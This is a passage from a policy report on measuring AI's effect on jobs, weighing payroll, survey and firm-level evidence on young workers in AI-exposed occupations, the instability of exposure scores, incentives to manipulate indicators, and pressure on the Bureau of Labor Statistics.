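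The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fall behind by 7 points in the payroll data but pull ahead by 25 in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024 because of new immigration estimates, which may explain some of the difference. With unweighted answers, the national gap is 4.7 points. These results suggest that the decline is real in office industries, but they don't support applying the 19 percent to all young Americans.

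The monthly CPS includes too few young workers to settle the matter. Suppose one month's sample has 1,800 workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations and 1,800 in others, which is roughly what you'd expect from a survey of its size. Each count has a margin of error of nearly 5 percent. The estimate needs four such counts, two before and two after, so its margin of error is about 9 points. The estimate of −8 in the example above would therefore be indistinguishable from zero. Pooling a year of interviews would help, but less than the larger number of interviews suggests, because many of the same people answer in several months.

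### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The most serious objection is that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen relative to other occupations months before ChatGPT was released. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates that risk for 22 broad groups of occupations from 2015 to October 2025, using monthly state records of people claiming unemployment benefits. Exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022 and vanished in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

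The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, and the loss of the advantage followed the rate closely. Exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but the extra effect was close to zero when they included them.

But unemployment claims are a poor test of the payroll finding. They come from people who have lost jobs, while the payroll study found that firms were hiring fewer beginners. A graduate whom nobody hires usually can't claim benefits, so they would not appear in Frank's records. Claims were also unusually low at the start of 2022, so some of the rise was a return to normal.

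Frank and colleagues' second dataset, 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, is better evidence on this question. Before ChatGPT existed, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking fewer highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader problem for graduates. When the economists gave every class twelve months of follow-up, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had still found work faster than their classmates. Graduates who took exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024 had seemed to search longer only because the classes had different amounts of follow-up data.

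Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the timing problem by extending their payroll series back to 2018, with a smaller set of firms. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, as office workers kept their jobs through the pandemic and others did not. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to roughly its starting level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward. The researchers argue that if the market had only been returning to normal, the fall should have stopped at the starting level.

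In their figures, the gap closed by 13 points in the 29 months or so before ChatGPT and opened by 17 in the 43 months after it. Both changes were about 5 points a year, with the second slightly slower. Someone who subtracted the earlier trend, as in the example above, would find no effect of AI. Someone who thinks the earlier fall was a correction with a natural end would keep all 17 points. The estimate therefore depends on what would have happened to these jobs after November 2022 without AI, which a longer series does not show.

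There is also no single correct starting date. Frank and colleagues point out that language models were improving steadily before ChatGPT made them famous, and that employers may base hiring on what they expect AI to do later. AI could therefore explain slow hiring at a few firms in the summer of 2022, but it is unlikely to explain a slowdown across law offices, engineering firms and insurers at once.

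### Interest rates, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adding information about each occupation to their model. The table gives the estimated change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the model takes into account | Estimate (points) | Margin of error |
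|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply to critics, that rates affect employment as a whole but poorly explain the disproportionate drop in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software and consulting firms in 2022.

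Remote work is a plausible alternative to AI as an explanation for weaker entry-level hiring, because employers may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job ads, found that the link between AI exposure and entry-level hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll records and still found a link. They attribute the different results to the data, though the two studies also define a junior worker differently.

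Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the jobs that language models can help with, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. Only two of the occupations suited to remote work are in the least exposed group. But remote work can't explain why young workers' employment also grew more slowly in highly exposed jobs that people do on site, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk.

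Education matters more, because adjusting for the share of workers in an occupation who have degrees halves the estimate, and the result is no longer clearly different from zero. If the pandemic damaged students' schooling, or if employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few people have degrees, and there it extends to workers of about 30, which is hard to explain by a poor market for graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems the best use of them.

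### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The payroll study can't do this, because ADP removes the names of its clients. In the strongest attempt, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, and linked the answers to government records of employment and pay. By Chandar's account, they found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and those that had not. Frank and colleagues cite a second wave of Danish data in which nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, with no measurable effect on earnings.

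Unlike the American studies, the Danish research draws on some information about actual AI use, and its records cover the whole country rather than one payroll company's customers. Users and nonusers already earned different wages before ChatGPT was released, so simply comparing their wages afterward would have made that difference look like an effect of AI.

Other studies of firms have found different results. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment at American companies that advertised for AI specialists, which they counted as adopters, fell from 2023 relative to other companies. But the adopters already differed from the other companies before adopting AI, and companies that recruit AI specialists are probably unusual in other ways. Bouke Klein Teeselink found a significant contraction in entry-level hiring at British firms exposed to AI. Chandar suggests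 that differences in labor markets, measures of adoption or statistical methods may explain why the Danish and American results differ.

Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't can also give a wrong estimate. Adopters may take customers from the other firms, and a firm that stops hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year would be counted as a non-adopter.

### A different score can change the result

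All the comparisons of occupations depend on the exposure score. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three advanced AI models apply the same scoring rules to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between the models was as low as 57 percent. Their estimate of AI's effect on employment by county went from a significant loss to an insignificant gain, depending on which model's scores they used.

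Another problem with scores built from Claude's usage records is that they partly measure who Claude's customers are. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that people in computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52 percent of those on its enterprise channel, but only 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

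To test how much the choice of usage records matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a score like Anthropic's, each from different records, and ran the same analysis of 13.1 million survey responses from 2015 to 2024. A standard increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude and by 0.22 points with the latest. Switching from consumer to enterprise data from the same period reversed the sign of the effect.

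They then adjusted the usage records to match the actual mix of American jobs. The estimated effect shrank by 93 percent with Anthropic's data and by 42 percent with Microsoft's, whose users are more like the workforce. The adjustment may go too far, because it removes real differences in exposure as well as differences in who happens to subscribe. Programmers, for example, use Claude heavily partly because it does their work well.

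Other researchers have found that their results change little with the choice of exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to Eloundou's, and employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent with each. Frank and colleagues also found the same timing with several scores. One likely reason is that these studies mostly sort occupations into a few large groups. If one AI model gives every task a higher rating than another does, the average rises but the order of the occupations may hardly change. Chandar adds that Eloundou's ratings from 2023 closely match how people used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025.

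Chandar also argues that the payroll results help to confirm the scores, because a worthless score could not predict changes in employment. But this confirmation is only partial, since a score that only picked out office jobs would also have predicted falling employment if office jobs were declining for other reasons.

An indicator's publisher can use the BLS categories as the main grouping, since BLS has no product to sell and its method of combining ranks limits the influence of any one score. The publisher should also show two other versions of the estimate beside it, one using a purely theoretical score and one using an observed score. If BLS revises the categories, the publisher should calculate the whole series with both the old and new ones. Otherwise an occupation that moves from "moderate" to "high" could change the trend without anyone gaining or losing a job. Yin's *Workers deserve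 more honest estimates of AI job risk* urges public institutions to be explicit about uncertainty, and showing the three estimates side by side would make it clearer than a footnote would.

### When agreement is worth something

In the gig dispute, household surveys and tax records showed opposite trends. Several private surveys agreed with one another, but largely because they used the same broad definition. Matching people's survey answers to their own tax records was more informative because the two sources had different faults.

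ADP payroll records, the CPS and graduates' earnings all suggest that young people are having more trouble getting into work exposed to AI. Each source has different gaps, so a quirk of ADP's client list is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the studies all compare exposed with unexposed groups around the end of 2022, so anything else that hurt office work at that time would bias all their results. More studies of this kind would add little evidence about whether AI is the cause.

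Evidence from a different design is worth more, even when less precise. California's unemployment claims provide a partial check. Equitable Growth reports that a tracker built on them showed rising claims among highly exposed workers who were well educated, worked in San Francisco or worked in technology, though its creators caution that other influences could explain this. California is also one of the few states where Frank and colleagues found a rise in computer workers' unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. Since the payroll study found its steepest declines in the states that use Claude most, the most useful next study would link the occupations in state wage records to firms' own reports of when they adopted AI.

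The payroll study, the CPS studies, the Danish comparison of firms and the surveys in which executives answered for their own companies all found little or no effect on the workforce as a whole. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll comparison every month, so a wider decline among older workers in exposed jobs should show up there within weeks, whatever its cause.

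## Protect the number from people with a stake in it

Most of the errors described so far were honest mistakes. BLS wrote confusing questions in 2017, and Katz and Krueger surveyed a panel with too many freelancers. But once a figure affects money or reputations, some people have a reason to influence it, and they can do so in four ways. Workers and firms can change what they report. The producer can choose a definition that gives a flattering result. A company that owns the data can stop sharing them or choose what outsiders see. A government can pressure the statistical agency.

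### When a measure becomes a target

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to fight inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern observed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." By Goodhart's own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the remark was a throwaway joke. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

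This can happen without anyone cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types, only one of which involves people who set out to game the measure. But Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a paper for a 1974 seminar that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Some departments, under pressure to raise it, rewarded burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This raised the share but gave the worst offenders the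 best deals, and some burglars probably confessed to crimes they had not committed.

An indicator of AI displacement could have the same two effects. Suppose an employer dismisses 1,000 people, and software has taken over the work of 50 of them. If a state pays extra benefits to anyone whose employer blames AI, the employer can help its departing staff by blaming AI for all 1,000. If the state instead charges a levy of $5,000 for each job lost to AI, the employer would owe $250,000 if it reported accurately, so it has a reason to report none. It could also avoid the levy by waiting for people to leave and not replacing them, so the levy would change how companies cut jobs as well as what they report.

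Parents reported more side income to get a larger tax credit, and employers seem more willing to blame AI for job cuts when speaking to investors than on a state form. By contrast, nobody's pay or benefits depended on how they answered the CWS. This rules out one source of error, though the answers could still be inaccurate.

### Who paid for the gig estimates

Several of the largest gig estimates came from companies that sell services to freelancers or to the firms that hire them. Upwork published its survey with the Freelancers Union for several years, and Edelman Intelligence, the research arm of a public relations firm, ran it. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub, the survey included temp agency workers, who are on a payroll, and people who freelanced on the side. MBO Partners, which manages contractors for large businesses, estimated that there were about 72 million independent workers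 in 2023, including people who did such work only occasionally. BLS counted 11.9 million people who were contractors in their main job that year.

It is reasonable to count everyone who does occasional freelance work. The sponsors' interests mattered because Upwork and the Freelancers Union chose to put that count in the headline instead of the number of people living on freelance income. The two probably disagree about many labor laws, but both gained from a large number, so having two sponsors did not act as a check.

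The surveys were still useful. The sponsors published enough detail for Mishel to pick out the people who had no employer and recalculate the figure. They also asked much the same thing each year, so the series gives some idea of the trend. Freelancers rose from 34 percent of the workforce in 2014 to 36 percent in 2017, a much smaller increase than the headlines suggested.

Uber's data had similar strengths and weaknesses. In 2015 Krueger and Jonathan Hall, Uber's head of policy research, published a study based on the company's records. Krueger was a consultant to Uber while they drafted it. The study compared what drivers received from Uber with taxi drivers' wages, without subtracting the cost of fuel and wear on the car. But it showed that about half of drivers worked 15 hours a week or less, which nobody outside the company could have established at the time.

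New York City's taxi regulator later collected trip and pay data from the app companies without depending on their goodwill. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used the data in 2018 to calculate that 85 percent of drivers would gain from a minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses. The two studies covered different years and places, so sponsorship cannot explain the whole difference in tone. But because the city had collected the data itself, Uber had no say in what the researchers could calculate.

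### Companies that own the evidence on AI

A company can damage an indicator by cutting off the data behind it. For years ADP gave the Federal Reserve anonymized weekly payroll data. The Wall Street Journal reported that ADP stopped in 2025, soon after a Fed governor, Christopher Waller, cited the data in a speech. Weeks later a government shutdown interrupted the official job figures as well. The best-known study of AI and young workers, and the dashboard that updates it each month, both depend on ADP data.

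The companies that sell AI models have even more control over data on what people use them for. Anthropic decides which of its products' records to publish and when, and how to classify a conversation as automation or collaboration. It had to publish both its consumer and enterprise data before Yin and Ogut could show that the two give opposite results. For OpenAI's study with Upwork, outsiders have only the two companies' own comparisons.

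An AI company could have reasons to want either a high or a low estimate of job displacement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that AI leaders often amplify fears of mass job loss, and cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 20 percent. A high figure suggests that the product can do real work, but it also invites regulation. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's interest simply by lowering its figure.

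Researchers can have a stake in the number too. The sociologist Antonio Casilli points out in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI* that Brynjolfsson has a stake in Workhelix, a company that sells a task-based method for measuring AI's impact, and that the payroll study relies on Anthropic's usage data. The second criticism applies only to the finding that jobs declined where people hand tasks over to AI. The main gap between exposed and other young workers is based on Eloundou's ratings instead, but Eloundou and two of the three coauthors worked at OpenAI or an affiliated research organization, so a similar concern applies.

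Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an official index built from AI companies' records. The companies already count the tokens, or pieces of text, that their models process. They would convert these counts to a common unit, sort them by customers' industry and region, remove identifying details and send the totals to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the rules. Firms would not have to fill in new forms, and the results would be available much sooner than those of a survey.

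But the companies would still control the data, because they would total it before the government saw it. Tokens are also a poor measure of work. If an update made an insurer's model reason at greater length, so that each letter it drafted took 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000, measured AI use would grow fivefold even if the number of letters and staff stayed the same. The common unit would prevent this only if someone revised it with each new model. It would be better to give the Census Bureau the detailed records, under the law that already protects businesses' confidential survey answers, and have its staff classify them.

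### TechEquity's review of 28 studies

TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on the tech industry's effects on workers, examined 28 studies of AI and jobs that news articles and opinion pieces had often cited (*White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?*, 2026). Thirteen concluded that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, 13 found it unclear whether, when or how this would happen, and two expected new jobs to offset the losses.

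The studies drew on government statistics, AI companies' usage records and other corporate data, such as hiring and firing records. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a summary for the public, states that some of the most cited studies relied on AI companies' data alone, while the 13 uncertain ones tended to combine more sources. More than half of the studies that found displacement used an AI model to decide which tasks AI could do, and some used the same model whose abilities they were assessing. Equitable Growth also questions whether a chatbot can judge its own capabilities.

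TechEquity's count supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that the more rigorous studies are the more uncertain ones. It grouped studies that measure job losses with studies that forecast them, and forecasts almost have to start from what AI can do, so data source and result would be linked even if nobody were biased. The selection also reflects what journalists chose to cite. TechEquity has a position of its own too, telling workers in its summary that in many cases they are "losing to a story being told about a machine."

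Still, using a model to rate its own abilities is a weakness. Models disagree so much in their ratings that researchers who rely on one need to show that their result holds when a different model does the rating. This applies whether or not an AI company paid for the work.

### Pressure on the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (American Statistical Association, 2025) notes that McEntarfer was in the middle of a four-year term fixed by law. The commissioner plays no part in producing the job estimates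 and sees them only shortly before release, according to the association's *Statements Supporting Official Statistics* (2025).

Revisions of this kind are a normal result of publishing quickly. Manning and Mance explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that BLS usually has only 9 to 16 days to collect employers' answers before it calculates the first estimate. It accepts late answers for another six weeks and publishes two updated estimates. BLS later corrects the series with unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employers and arrive seven to nine months after the month they describe. If a commissioner somehow inflated the first estimate, employers' own tax filings would therefore contradict it within about a year.

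Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the agency for a year. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, in a 51–47 vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Hours earlier, BLS had announced its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

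There is no evidence that anyone altered the data. BLS has continued to publish bad news, including job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. But an agency can respond to pressure less visibly, for example by delaying a new series that might embarrass someone. An AI indicator that waits six months to see whether employers refill jobs will need frequent revisions, and a publisher who fears punishment for revising figures has a reason not to start such an indicator.

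In Argentina, pressure did change the figures. In 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and official inflation then stayed at around 8 to 10 percent. The economist Alberto Cavallo, who collected prices from supermarket websites, found that the true rate was over 20 percent. The government fined private consultants for publishing their own estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for its statistics.

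### A smaller agency with fewer answers

Staff losses and budget cuts have also weakened BLS. Its staff fell from 2,321 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 1,846 on July 1, 2026, a drop of 20.5 percent (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, *2026 Midyear Update*, 2026). More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the beginning of 2026, by Mutikani's account, and most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level. Its budget had already shrunk by 19 percent after inflation since 2009, according to Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025), which drew on a 2024 report.

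The Bureau of Labor Statistics has reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 detailed producer price indexes. Because of the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, it could not publish an unemployment rate for October, the first time it had missed a month. In March 2025, the administration disbanded an outside panel that advised federal agencies on economic statistics.

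Fewer people answer the surveys, too. The Census Bureau has reported a steady decline in response rates for all its household surveys, including the CPS, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The CPS rate fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to below 70 percent by 2025. Manning and Mance describe a similar problem in the survey of employers. Goldschlag puts the BTOS response rate at 10 to 15 percent. The Bureau and BLS have been working to modernize the CPS since 2023, but Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025) reports that staff losses across the statistical agencies have affected modernization and computer work most.

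The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut most statistical agencies further and move BLS from the Department of Labor to the Department of Commerce. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, makes it easier to fire career officials whose work influences policy. The administration has applied it to statisticians in the White House budget office. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Reuters that extending the category to the statistical agencies would undermine trust.

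A government that wants to avoid a figure on AI layoffs can leave positions vacant and questions unfunded, and nobody will be able to point to a false number. Lack of money has already led to a twelve-year gap in the CWS and ended BLS's count of mass layoffs, under presidents of both parties.

### What the safeguards can do

Producers who publish their definition and method before they see any results cannot later pick the version that makes the best headline. Potok (2024), in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, notes that many US federal standards came only after agencies had collected inconsistent data. Potok, a former US chief statistician, would like research on AI to feed into common definitions early. But a definition fixed in advance can still be misleading, as Upwork's was.

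A release calendar stops a publisher from holding back bad news until after an election or a shareholders' meeting. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to keep one for major economic indicators and to publish the data as soon as practicable. AI companies release usage data when they choose. The calendar should also list the dates of planned revisions, so that they are harder to mistake for politically motivated corrections. A calendar does not fix errors in the data, and it did not help when the government shut down.

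Published code and individual records let outsiders repeat the calculation. Katz and Krueger could reproduce BLS's figures exactly because BLS releases the anonymous answers to the CWS. Privacy limits what agencies can release, particularly about businesses, which are easier to recognize than people. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level BTOS figures to protect confidentiality. Researchers can apply to work with detailed records at secure sites, but Potok describes the process as cumbersome and open in practice to few people. Even full access would not reveal a problem that occurred before the data reached the agency, such as an AI company's choice of which conversations to include.

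Legal independence has proved weaker than it looked. A 2018 law requires federal statistical agencies to be objective, and a 2024 regulation requires their parent departments to respect that. Neither these rules nor the fixed term protected McEntarfer's job, and no such rule guarantees a budget. Keeping the commissioner separate from the estimates seems to have worked better, because replacing her did not change the calculation. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that BLS will announce it in advance with the supporting research. Congress could write that promise into law so that it doesn't depend on who is commissioner.

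Audits find false reports that outsiders could not detect. Campbell describes a school program in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The investigations of randomly chosen layoffs suggested earlier would find false reports about AI's role, as long as they included employers that reported no AI involvement. Audits are expensive, and they rarely help with vacancies that employers never advertised.

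Penalties work best when a report is clearly true or false. A state can fine a company for claiming that a dismissed clerk's work had ended when software was doing it, but would struggle to fine one for deciding that AI was not a "substantial" cause. If the question is vague, a heavy penalty may encourage lawyers at every company to advise the same cautious answer. Penalties also do little against overstatement in press releases, which are not reports to the state.

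Sources with opposed incentives can check each other. If employers gain from understating AI's role and workers gain from overstating it, an event that both report is probably real, and the gap between their totals gives some idea of the uncertainty. Campbell noted that a teachers' union acted as a watchdog in a later school contracting program in Seattle. This safeguard fails if the sources share an interest, as Upwork and the Freelancers Union did. Combining sources can also make each one less worth manipulating. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), a theoretical study of scoring systems, found that averaging several models reduces the costs of manipulation.

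The strongest protection is to ensure that nobody gains or loses anything from their own answer. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) urges Congress and the administration to prevent data collected for statistics from being used to enforce laws or regulate firms. For AI displacement, this means asking employers about it in a confidential survey and deciding who gets benefits or pays penalties through a separate process with its own evidence. Officials then could not use the survey to find the workers who need help. The separation would also not remove every motive to misreport, because an industry may still want to keep the total low if a high one would trigger a new policy.

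### A test for any indicator

Before relying on an indicator, a user can ask who would gain from moving it, how easily they could move it, and what evidence would reveal that they had. The table applies these questions to the main indicators of AI displacement.

| Indicator | Who gains from moving it | How cheaply | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's tally of AI job cuts | Executives who want layoffs to look like progress | One sentence in an announcement | State wage records showing that the company refilled the jobs |
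| State layoff notices that ask about AI | Employers who want to avoid publicity or disputes | A blank box, or a narrow reading of "substantial part" | Investigations of a random sample of notices, including blank ones |
| Census Bureau questions on AI and staffing | No single firm, since answers are confidential; possibly a government that wants less attention to job losses | For a government, cutting the budget or dropping the questions | A missed release or a gap in the series |
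| Employment gap in ADP payroll data | Researchers who want a striking result; ADP, if the data become awkward | A different age group or starting month; ending access | Code that outsiders can rerun; the same comparison in state wage records |
| Exposure scores from AI companies' usage data | The companies that sell the models | Choosing which product's records to publish | A comparison of several companies' data; an auditor with access to the full records |

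By this test, Challenger's tally is the easiest to influence, because an employer can easily cite AI in a press release and few people will check the jobs a year later. The Census Bureau's questions are the hardest for any company to influence, though they are the most exposed to budget cuts and offer no "do not know" option on staffing. For policy decisions, it is generally better to use the Census figures and press for better questions, because a survey team can fix its questions more readily than anyone can remove an executive's reason to impress investors.

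The last column matters most for a new indicator. If the publisher cannot name any evidence that would expose manipulation, it should arrange for some before the first release, for instance by budgeting for a yearly sample of investigations. Once the figure becomes important, the people who benefit from it will have a reason to oppose such investigations.

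## Combine several measures and explain their disagreements

Any single indicator of AI displacement will miss some kinds of job loss, however well its publisher protects it. A small set of indicators can cover more if their errors have different causes. Suppose each of two indicators is wrong in one year out of five. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same year only about once in 25 years. If the same recessions cause both to err, both could be wrong as often as once in five years, and the second indicator would add almost nothing.

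Indicators with different faults will often disagree, so the publisher also needs a way to find out why.

### Removing the differences one at a time

Researchers made progress on counting gig workers when they stopped arguing over which source was right. They listed how two sources differed, removed the differences one at a time and examined the remaining gap. Katz and Krueger did this with their own panel and the official survey. Abraham and colleagues went further by matching people's survey answers to their tax records.

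The method also works for AI job losses. Challenger counted 54,694 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey of firms that winter, 2 percent of the firms using AI said AI had reduced their staff. The two figures differ in at least five ways.

| Difference | Challenger | Census Bureau | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Jobs | Firms | Ask firms how many jobs |
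| Employers | Those that announce cuts, mostly large | All sizes | Compare large firms only |
| Event | Planned cuts | Staff numbers that have already fallen | Leave out cuts planned for later years |
| Period | Month of the announcement | Six months before the answer | Use the same six months for both |
| Audience | Investors and the press | The Bureau, in confidence | Look up what companies on Challenger's list told the Bureau |

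Roughly converting both measures to jobs shows that "almost no firms" and "tens of thousands of jobs" are similar amounts. The Bureau's result amounts to about 0.36 percent of all firms. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so about 22,000 of them had lost staff to AI. If each lost a single job, that makes 22,000 jobs in six months, while Challenger's average for six months of 2025 was about 30,000. The two measures probably describe different employers, since a dentist who doesn't replace a bookkeeper won't announce it. The true total could therefore be closer to the sum of the two figures than to either one. A better estimate would require the Bureau to ask how many jobs were involved.

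When a publisher reconciles two counts one difference at a time, the order can change how much of the gap each difference explains. Suppose a broad count finds 40,000 lost jobs and a narrow one finds 10,000, because the broad count covers twice as long a period and twice as many employers. Halving the period first removes 20,000 jobs, and halving the employers then removes 10,000. Halving the employers first reverses those amounts. A publisher should show both orders, or at least avoid calling either difference the main one.

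Writing the list down before doing any arithmetic also makes it harder to keep adding adjustments until the gap disappears. An unexplained remainder is a useful result in itself. Katz and Krueger reported that they could not account for about one point of their gap.

### What the National Academies recommended

In *Measuring Alternative Work Arrangements for Research and Policy* (2020), a committee of the private, nonprofit National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised BLS on how to modernize the CWS, its survey of nonstandard work. The Labor Department sponsored the study. The committee concluded that no single source could answer every question about such work. It wanted BLS to use household surveys for what people know about themselves, and to get the rest from employers, tax records and commercial data such as bank transactions.

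To capture work that the survey missed, it recommended that BLS ask people who reported no job whether they had done anything for pay, both in the past week and over a longer period such as a month. Most people who work through apps do so in no more than three months of the year, so a question about one week misses many of them. It also recommended that BLS ask people with one job about side work, and replace the description of a contractor as someone who finds their own customers.

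To make room, the committee suggested dropping the questions on temp agencies and contract firms. Temps often name the client as their employer instead of the agency that pays them, so the survey counts far fewer temps than employers report. The committee also wanted fewer questions about whether a job was expected to last, because people found them hard to answer and policymakers had made little use of the results.

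BLS followed part of this advice in July 2023. It asked about second jobs, dropped the phrase about finding customers and replaced its failed questions on app work, but it still published figures for temps, contract-firm workers and contingent jobs. A reasonable argument for keeping those figures is that dropping them would have ended series that go back to 1995. Its main percentages are still shares of employed people, classified by their main job. *How To Help Improve Understanding of Alternative Work Arrangements*, a comment from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had urged BLS to also report on people who do such work to supplement their income.

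The trouble with temps is another reason to ask workers what happened to them rather than what their employer's motives were. The committee also suggested that BLS could test new questions on households about to rotate out of the sample, since the questions might change how people answer the main survey later. BLS could test questions on AI the same way.

### Economists' plans for AI data

In January 2025 the American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts for a 90-minute session on AI data. Its summary, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the faults of each kind of data, much as the gig researchers had. Data from individual companies are detailed, but companies choose whether to share them. If those that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data, published studies will make displacement look smaller than it is.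 Government surveys represent the whole economy but depend on federal funding, which the participants already feared for.

The participants also worried about the question "Do you use AI?" As software makers build AI into ordinary products, nearly every firm will soon be able to say yes. The same thing happened with the internet. By the end of 2000, 89 percent of American businesses with at least 100 employees used it for basic purposes such as email, but only 13 percent used it for more advanced ones such as online sales. The participants suggested asking instead whether a firm had built its own AI tools, hired outsiders to build them, or bought products that contained AI.

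Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations in response to similar concerns. They include asking firms about AI every year, tracking AI start-ups and university graduates, standardizing the usage data that AI companies publish, and paying for more research with confidential records. The most important for measuring displacement is to link firms' answers about AI to their workers' wage records.

### Linking firms' answers to their workers' records

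The Census Bureau holds both halves of the link but, as Equitable Growth notes, has not yet joined them.

Staff would first match each firm's survey answer to its wage records for the past several years. They would then match each firm that uses AI with firms that do not, choosing ones in the same industry and state, of similar size and with similar growth before AI arrived. Suppose the AI users go from 100 workers to 95 over two years, and the matched firms go from 100 to 98. The estimated effect of adopting AI is a loss of three workers per hundred. Staff could also see whether the loss came from more departures or fewer hires.

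Years of wage records would also show whether the shrinking firms that use AI heavily were already shrinking before they adopted it, which the survey could not show.

The sample is large enough to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. About 117,000 firms answered the Census Bureau's longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, and roughly 21,000 of them, or about 18 percent, used AI. The sample would be thin for narrow groups, such as young clerks at insurers in one state. The start dates for AI use also need care, because a firm that said no in September 2025 and yes that December may have changed its answer only because the Bureau had broadened its question.

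The comparison group of firms that do not use AI is also shrinking. More than four in five firms still say they do not use it, but that will not last if the economists in San Francisco were right. The Bureau should therefore start linking now, using its existing questions, and add questions on how heavily firms use AI before so many answer "yes" that the answer reveals little about how they differ.

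Three of Goldschlag's other recommendations would make the link more useful.

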